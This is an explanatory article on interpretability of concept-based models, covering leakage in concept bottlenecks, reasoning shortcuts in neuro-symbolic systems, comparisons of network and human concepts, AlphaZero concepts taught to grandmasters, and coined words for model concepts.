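When a network stores facts in an external database, its weights still determine when to look something up, what to search for and what to infer from the result. They also hold the general knowledge that no triple expresses. A database of facts would not have corrected the network that judged lipstick from people's eyes, because its fault was in how it used the image rather than in a false fact.

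## When a unit carries more than its name says

Suppose a language model's "sports" unit leaks information about gender, scoring 0.9 on reports about men's football and 0.7 on reports about women's football. Both scores round to "present", so the unit would pass a test of whether it detects sports. But a later layer can use the difference. If "he" and "she" are otherwise tied, and this layer adds 20 × (score − 0.8) to the logit for "he", then that logit is 2 higher than the logit for "she" in the men's report and 2 lower in the women's. The model gives the right pronoun a probability of 88% in both.

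A person who sees the 0.7 might raise it to 1 to confirm that the women's report is about sports. "He" then leads by 4 and its probability rises to 98%, so an edit meant for the topic changes the gender. Lowering the score to fix a pronoun would weaken the topic.

Debole and colleagues give a similar example, in which an image classifier encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the name helps it predict "male".

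### Scores for "is 4" that reveal odd and even

Leakage can arise even when training does nothing to encourage it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used a set of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no fours or fives. They trained one network to score the concepts "is 4" and "is 5", and a second to tell odd from even using only those two scores. The second network reached 69% accuracy, even though both concepts are absent from every image and their true values would allow only 50%, the same as guessing.

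The odd-or-even task could not have shaped the first network's scores, because that network had finished training before the task began. The scores carried the information because they were continuous. Each score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so a 9 might get 0.05 and a 0 only 0.001. The "is 4" score therefore partly tracked the main way the images differed, and that single quantity was enough to separate odd from even with 86% accuracy. Scores for random, meaningless concepts also leaked information, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

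Joint training makes leakage worse because it trains the units to carry anything that helps predict the label. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knee X-rays through a single concept, for each of ten concepts in turn. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error of 0.59–0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44–0.50, which is lower than the concept alone allows. With all ten concepts the joint model's error was 0.42, so a single unit could carry most of what the ten units carried together. The independently trained models had errors of 0.58–0.79, close to those from the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only method of the three that works as intended.

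An incomplete list of concepts also makes a unit more likely to carry extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts and a label that was positive if at least two of them were present. If only one of any two concepts is present, the label depends on the third, so a predictor given the true values of only two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with units for only two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its units also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information.

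### A bottleneck that doesn't limit information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces these results to the concept loss, which rewards a unit for containing everything about its concept but never penalises it for containing anything else. A unit could even encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

The paper tests this by leaving some properties of an image off the concept list and measuring how much of the uncertainty about them the bottleneck removes. On generated pictures of shapes, a standard bottleneck removed 18% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours, which were useful for the task, and 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was not. A concept embedding model removed 41% of the uncertainty about orientation, almost as much as an ordinary network.

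Unlisted properties usually have no labels, so researchers also measure leakage through the task label. *CBM-Bench* (2026) adopts a score that compares each predicted concept *ĉ* with its true value *c*:

leakage = max(0, (*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)) / *H*(*y*))

Here *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the label *y*, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty the concept removes. If knowing whether a bird really has a crest removes 10% of the uncertainty about its species, and the model's "crest" score removes 15%, the leakage is 0.05.

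Skirzyński and colleagues computed this score for their robot models, using one training run of each. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and the embedding model 0.098. Another design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low score can therefore mean either that the concepts are clean or that the model doesn't use them.

Other tests look for performance that true concepts could not support. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts any accuracy above the best possible from the true concepts as leakage, so it misses leakage in models that stay below that limit. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the CLIP scores behind a label-free bottleneck so that its units no longer match their names. Without leakage, accuracy on ten classes of images should then fall to 10%, but the label-free model leaked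 strongly because its final layer could read the class from the exact activations. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. Estimates of shared information are also somewhat unstable. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that these estimates depend on the type of classifier used, and they validated their measure mainly on artificial data.

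### What it costs to stop a leak

The most direct remedy for graded scores is to round every score to 0 or 1, which gives what are called hard concepts. The "sports" unit would then give 1 for both football reports, and the pronoun could not depend on it. But rounding discards real uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck*, two designs that build on hard concepts reached 69% and 62% accuracy on everyday photographs, compared with 74% for the standard bottleneck. Rounding also does not stop every leak. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the images. This is possible because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish over a million patterns.

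Independent training addresses the final layer instead. Because that layer learns only from true values, it cannot learn what the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 means. This reduces accuracy, and the loss can be large when important concepts are missing from the list.

An extra channel of unlabelled units is supposed to hold the missing information so that the named units encode only their own concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one to their three-concept model, it didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the two named ones.

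Independence penalties are meant to stop units from sharing information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that makes the units uncorrelated, and could still predict each of three concepts from any of the units. Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relationship. If *x* takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, then *x*² has no correlation with *x*, although *x* fully determines it. A stricter penalty could remove such relationships too, but it would distort concepts that are naturally correlated, such as the colours of a bird's wings and back.

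*There Was Never a Bottleneck* proposes a separate penalty on each unit that pulls it towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent, so the unit can carry little other information. The table shows task accuracy and what share of the uncertainty about useful unlisted properties the units still removed.

| Penalty | Shapes: leakage | Shapes: accuracy | Everyday photographs: leakage | Everyday photographs: accuracy |
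|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard bottleneck) | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Low | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On the shapes, the penalty worked, and accuracy collapsed because the listed concepts contain little information about the answer. The second row shows that even a small leakage score can matter, since 2.5% was enough to support perfect accuracy. On the photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points and removed almost none of the leakage.

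### The case for leaving some leakage in

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. With 22 concepts for the bird photographs, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 unlabelled units alongside the 22 named ones identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well.

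Models that combine named concept units with unlabelled ones normally respond poorly when a person corrects their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga fixes this by adding a loss that measures the error in the model's final prediction after the true concept values replace the predicted ones. The final layer then learns to use corrections while the unlabelled units supply the remaining information. With this loss, the model's accuracy rose as it received more true concept values.

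For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs in this model with those in the independently trained one. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 between two independently trained models and 2.0 without the extra loss. This suggests the model uses the named concepts in much the same way. However, the comparison leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights, and the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts. A person can correct a named concept when it is wrong, but the 500 other units have no names to guide a correction.

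### Entanglement in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B has the same arrangement on a far larger scale, with unknown concepts beside its known ones. It also meets the conditions that encourage leakage: its activations are graded, its concepts and output are trained together, and no vocabulary covers everything in the text. Teacher forcing and the independence loss are meant to counteract leakage.

Madsen and colleagues report that known and unknown representations separated more cleanly as they gave their test models more compute. But the correlation between the two groups rose late in Steerling-8B's main run, which shows that the trend across small models did not guarantee the same result in one long run.

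If unknown concepts duplicate known ones, deleting a known concept leaves part of it in place. The rise in correlation doesn't prove such duplication, because distinct concepts can naturally be correlated. An unknown concept for French street names, for example, should be active in many of the same passages as "France". Mahinpei and colleagues' test of uncorrelated units shows that low correlation wouldn't have proved the groups were separate either. A more direct check would be to train a probe to predict the known concepts' labels from the unknown activations alone, then delete a known concept and measure how much of its effect on the text remains.

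### A pedestrian recorded as a red light

In a reasoning shortcut, the model answers correctly even though a unit tracks something other than the concept it is named after. This differs from leakage, where the unit still tracks that concept. Reasoning shortcuts affect neuro-symbolic models, in which a network predicts concepts and fixed rules derive the answer from them. Developers often train these models only on the right answers, without concept labels, and rely on the rules to give each concept its intended meaning.

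*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network outputs "red light" in both cases, the car still stops when it should. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may also fail to stop for pedestrians.

| Scene | Concept the network reports | Car's action | Ambulance's action in an emergency | Right action for the ambulance |
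|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | None | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |

Ordinary testing on the first task would not expose the fault, even with every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the car always acts correctly. But its explanation would be wrong whenever it stopped for a pedestrian at a green light. Rounding the scores would not help, since the network can predict the wrong concept with complete certainty.

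### Counting the possible meanings

Labels and rules don't determine what the concepts mean if another assignment of concepts to inputs would also give the right answer on every training example. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains how to count these assignments. In the driving example, three of the four scenes mean "stop". A network can describe each of those three scenes with any of the three concept combinations that mean "stop", which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts.

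If *M* combinations lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of assignments by *M*^*M*. Suppose the car also has a concept for green lights and may go only if the light is green and there is no red light or pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations then mean "stop", so there are 7⁷, or 823,543, assignments.

The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the loss, and the assignments that the network can learn. For example, suppose a model must predict whether two binary digits differ. There are 15 shortcuts if it can interpret the pair in any way, but only one, swapping 0 and 1, if it must read each digit separately by the same method.

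More varied data can also help. Suppose a model learns to add handwritten digits from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, which also settles 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then settles 3 and 2. More varied data can't fix the driving example, because its rule treats pedestrians and red lights identically in every scene.

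These counts measure how many shortcuts a network could learn, not how often training ends in one. Marconato and colleagues say that frequency is hard to gauge in real applications, though many studies have found shortcuts in standard benchmarks. If the count is zero, and the rules handle uncertain concepts in a suitable way, a network that predicts the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts. Developers can estimate the count before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies whether a set of rules allows any shortcuts.

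### Settling the meaning, or admitting doubt

According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), direct concept labels are the only remedy that is both general and certain, but they are seldom available. In the worst case, the labels must cover every combination of concepts, which means over a million combinations for just 20 yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues report in their review that concept labels removed all shortcuts in benchmarks based on arithmetic and simple shapes. On a benchmark of real dashcam images, none of the four remedies that researchers had tried, including concept labels, removed them all.

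A few labels may be enough when each concept has a consistent appearance. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image per digit breaks the tie between assignments that fit the sums equally well. Pedestrians vary much more in appearance than handwritten fours, so a single example would probably resolve less of the ambiguity.

Changing the rules needs no labels. For example, a rule that red and green lights never appear together prevents a network from recording a pedestrian at a green light as a red light. But someone has to find the right rule, and there may not be one. Nobody can add a rule to arithmetic, for instance, to help a network recognise digits.

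*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) takes a less demanding approach, which leaves the ambiguity in place but makes the model's probabilities reflect it. For an image of a pedestrian, the model would give "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 50% each. People would then know not to trust either concept or reuse it in an ambulance, but could still trust "green light".

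Many models cannot express this kind of doubt because they treat concepts as independent. If "pedestrian" and "red light" each have an independent probability of 50%, there is a 25% chance that neither is present, so the car would go a quarter of the time. Training penalises this and pushes the model to give at least one of them a probability of 100%. The model needs to represent that exactly one is present, but that it is unclear which. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) shows that models with independent concepts can represent such doubt only very rarely.

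One way around this is to train several networks and compare their concepts. If one network stops the car based on "pedestrian" and another based on "red light", their disagreement reveals the ambiguity without any concept labels. This requires extra training, and it doesn't work if all the networks learn the same shortcut.

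## When the network's concepts are not human ones

A unit can have one clear meaning and still be hard to name if people have no matching concept. The neuron that seemed to mix cats and cars may be a mild case, if it really detects a V shape that they share. Concept labels don't help here, because nobody has a label to supply. The problem is more serious if capable networks sort the world differently from people.

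### Comparing similarity judgements

Researchers can compare a network with people by checking which things each treats as similar. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. To get a network's answer, researchers compute the dot product of the hidden states for each pair of pictures. The pair with the highest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

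Suppose the first entry of a hidden state measures how animal-like a thing is, and the second measures how green and leafy its texture is. A lizard is (1, 3), a leaf (0, 3) and a dog (3, 0). Using the dot product as the similarity score, the lizard and the leaf score 9, the lizard and the dog 3, and the leaf and the dog 0. The network therefore picks the dog as the odd one out, while most people would pick the leaf.

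THINGS, a widely used collection, has 4.7 million human choices about triplets of pictures, which show 1,854 objects in all. Guessing would match a person's choice 33% of the time. Because people disagree, even the best possible predictor would match only about 67%. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that the collectors estimated this limit by gathering 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets.

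Researchers can also use these choices to estimate how similar people find every pair of objects, about 1.7 million pairs. Correlating these estimates with the network's similarities gives one number for overall agreement.

### Do networks converge on one representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

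Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. For each picture, they find the pictures that one model places closest to it, do the same with a second model, and measure how much the two lists overlap. Among 78 vision models, the overlap was greater between those that solved more tasks. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

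Some measures of similarity are high even for unrelated networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. Longer hidden states produce more chance similarity, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to choose the best match to report. They corrected for both by shuffling the data so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, then counting only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. The apparent convergence on measures of overall structure then largely disappeared. The networks were still similar in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart those items were.

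Chance contributes little to scores on the neighbour measure. With ten neighbours chosen from 1,000 other items, two unrelated models would score 0.01, so a score of 0.16 reflects something the models share, although most of their neighbours differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only on this measure. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), such measures cannot establish that two networks represent the same thing, because different properties that occur together could produce the same pattern.

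Even if all networks converged on the same representation, its concepts might not be human ones. Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks converge toward a shared model of reality, but people may divide reality up differently. They also acknowledge that networks may come to resemble people partly because researchers try to build human-like systems, and that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts that other systems don't share.

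### Human-like dimensions with different contents

More direct evidence comes from giving networks the same task as people. Changde Du and colleagues (2024) did this with the THINGS objects in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and found that 66 interpretable dimensions could account for them. Xinhua (2025) reports that these dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, and that models trained on images as well as text matched human choices better.

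Some dimensions of people's own concepts don't have simple names. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions estimated from human choices, including "food-related" and "red", but also "coarse pattern or many things" and "decay-related or grainy".

A dimension can also have a plausible name without matching a human concept. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) simulated 20 million choices by VGG-16, an image network, and summarised them with 70 dimensions. They summarised the human choices with 68. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55. Most human dimensions concerned what an object is or does, while more of the network's concerned appearance or mixed the two.

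In a study by Mahner and colleagues, one of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but it was low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and mesh. The researchers had checked the network's dimensions with heat maps, generated pictures and altered images, and the results largely fitted the names people had given. The mismatch became clear only when they looked for pictures on which the human and network dimensions disagreed. Someone who names units from their strongest examples could easily miss it.

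Language models match people less well on features of words that are tied to the senses and movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found this gap by comparing human and model ratings of about 4,442 words, although the models matched people well on other features, such as emotion. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), linked GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 to its additional training on images. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise found that a language model's concepts fell short of the human limit in predicting people's odd-one-out choices. The differences were largest where people had chosen by colour or texture.

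### Shared categories, different typical members

People also treat some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin for birds. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models reflect this, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s psychology experiments.

One study clustered items by their representations in each of more than 40 models and compared the clusters with human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was about 0.55 in the models' best layers. The study also measured how close each item was to its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with human ratings of how typical the item was. Most correlations were below 0.2.

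Larger models' concepts were not consistently closer to human ones. BERT, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 on categories, as well as or better than models 100 times larger. It also had one of the higher typicality correlations, at 0.38. This counts against the idea that scale alone will align networks' concepts with human ones, although the study could not include the leading closed models. The study also measured typicality by distance from a category's name, and a model might represent it in some other form.

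Shani and colleagues go further and argue that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by

*L* = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. For eight animals in two groups of four, it is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Distortion is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group, and β sets its weight in the score. The models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models compress efficiently but lose nuance.

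That comparison is weaker evidence than the typicality test. The models' clusters came from k-means, which searches for groups with low distortion, so they should beat almost any categories that people chose for other reasons. The *L* scores also did not correlate significantly with performance on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

### Training a network towards human judgements

One response to such mismatches is to change the network. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, first measured where vision models differ from people. They collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet: coarse triplets of broadly different things, fine triplets of things from one category, and boundary triplets, which test whether two things belong together and the third does not. They then trained the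 models with a method called AligNet and tested them again.

| Triplets | Agreement between people | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Boundary | 89% | 70–94% | Up to 93% |

A model's score is the share of triplets on which it matches the majority answer. Individual people often differ from the majority, so a model can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. Before training, the models did worst on coarse triplets. They could tell a dog from a cat but did not reliably place dogs nearer to fish than to objects that merely looked similar.

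AligNet first uses a small amount of human data to train a teacher, which is an existing vision model whose hidden states **x** go through one extra step, *W***x** + **b**. Training adjusts *W* and **b** until the resulting similarities predict the THINGS choices, including how uncertain people were. In the lizard example, doubling the first entry and halving the second turns the lizard into (2, 1.5), the leaf into (0, 1.5) and the dog into (6, 0). The lizard and the dog now score 12 and the lizard and the leaf score 2.25, so the leaf is the odd one out. A penalty keeps *W* close to a uniform scaling, which preserves most of the model's information about close neighbours.

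The researchers then used the teacher to sort the pictures in ImageNet into clusters, and drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher estimated the probability that each pair was the most similar, such as 80% for the lizard and the dog. This gave the researchers far more examples than people could label. Finally, they trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

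Before training, one of the students placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. The students' uncertainty about the coarse triplets also became more closely correlated with how long people took to answer them, rising from less than 0.2 before training to about 0.5 after.

The training also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset when the models had to learn new classes from one example each. On photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Organising a network around human categories therefore need not reduce its performance. But people defined the classes in these tests, which gives such a network an advantage it might not have in a field where networks surpass people.

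AligNet also doesn't name any unit or show that a person can correct a unit. It brings the network's similarities closer to those people judge, which may make it easier to find directions that fit human labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that people's judgements vary and contain flaws, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The other response is to teach people the network's concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that guided AlphaZero's moves but that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

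Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches possible continuations. The researchers compared the hidden states along its preferred line with those along rejected lines. For each concept, they looked for a direction with as few nonzero entries as possible on which the preferred line scored higher at every step, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. If the preferred line has the hidden state (2, 1) and the rejected one (0, 1), the direction (1, 0) separates them without using the second entry.

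The concepts came only from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The first of two filters kept concepts that could be taught to another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. The earlier version trained on some of these positions and was then tested on new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

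The second filter tested novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and found the main directions along which the hidden states varied in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

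The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
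|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

Together, the four grandmasters gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. All four improved, but the last gained only one puzzle. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. Unrelated positions helped student networks less than positions chosen for the concept, but nobody has shown that the same holds for grandmasters.

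One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. A grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and later solved two of four new ones. In one line of play, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a lasting positional advantage, against the usual principle of not trading a valuable piece for less valuable ones. Another concept, which favoured space over material, seems not to have been learned. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards.

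The study is good evidence that experts can learn some of a network's unfamiliar patterns from examples, without first naming them. It doesn't show that they could correct those patterns. The test counted agreement with AlphaZero as success, so it could not show whether a grandmaster would notice when one of AlphaZero's concepts was wrong.

### New words for machine concepts

People can learn a concept from puzzles, but they still need a short way to refer to it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words, some to express human concepts to a model and others to express a model's concepts to people. A new word for a model's version of "sentiment" would also remind researchers that the model's concept may differ from the human one.

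To create such a word, they add a token to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. Training uses prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The model's other weights stay fixed, so it behaves as before when the word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemma. For one word, the preferred answers met a requested length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. In the test, Gemma never met these limits when asked in ordinary English, but often did when the prompt contained the new word. Another new word, meaning "diverse", made Gemma's guesses much more varied when it was repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma usually said 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses, while random guessing would succeed 69% of the time within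 ten.

Both words taught the model a human concept. A third word was meant to capture Gemma's own idea of a good answer, so the researchers trained it on answers that Gemma had scored high or low. Gemma then gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good. It often gave its lowest scores to refusals, which partly shows what the word means. But the researchers had decided in advance to look for a concept of quality, so they did not test whether they could find an unfamiliar one.

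In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers asked models to explain their new words in plain language. One word was trained to produce wrong answers, and the model accurately explained that it meant incorrect answers. Several new words also worked together in one prompt. The researchers could check the explanations because they knew what each word was supposed to mean. An explanation of a concept people had never encountered would be harder to check.

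One objection is that existing language is enough, because a longer description can express any concept that lacks a word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. For example, a person with no word for "house" would have to describe one each time, and could not easily talk about a houseboat.

### The dilemma of vocabulary

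Part of a model's ability may depend on patterns for which people have no concept. If every prediction must pass through human concepts alone, the model loses that part of its ability, unless units named after human concepts also encode those patterns. Adding units for any pattern that helps the network predict preserves the ability, but people may not understand some of those units well enough to recognise mistakes in them.

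This matters more for some tasks than others. Ten concepts that radiologists already used were enough for grading knees from X-rays. In chess, a vocabulary limited to what grandmasters already knew would leave out some of AlphaZero's concepts.

A model can use both labelled and unlabelled concepts, as Steerling-8B does. It then retains abilities that the labels don't cover, and people can study the most important unlabelled concepts and name them later. Until they understand such a concept, they can switch it off but can't judge whether it is wrong. The more a model surpasses human knowledge, the more of its predictions may depend on unlabelled concepts.

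Hewitt and colleagues expect the unlabelled part to grow in systems that outperform people, because such systems would know how to do things that people don't yet. If networks and people were converging, it would shrink with scale. Teaching can narrow the gap, but only for concepts that people are able to learn. The players who were taught AlphaZero's concepts were among the best in the world, and most users couldn't correct a concept that only players at that level can follow.

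Science may have the same problem. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. In it, Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, probably in the near future. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. According to the excerpt, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles to learn from, and scientists would probably be dissatisfied with methods they could not fully explain to their peers.

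Krenn still hopes that tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces so that physicists could look for an error in one piece at a time. Without such pieces, physicists could test a solution's predictions by experiment, but if a prediction failed, they would not know which idea to correct.
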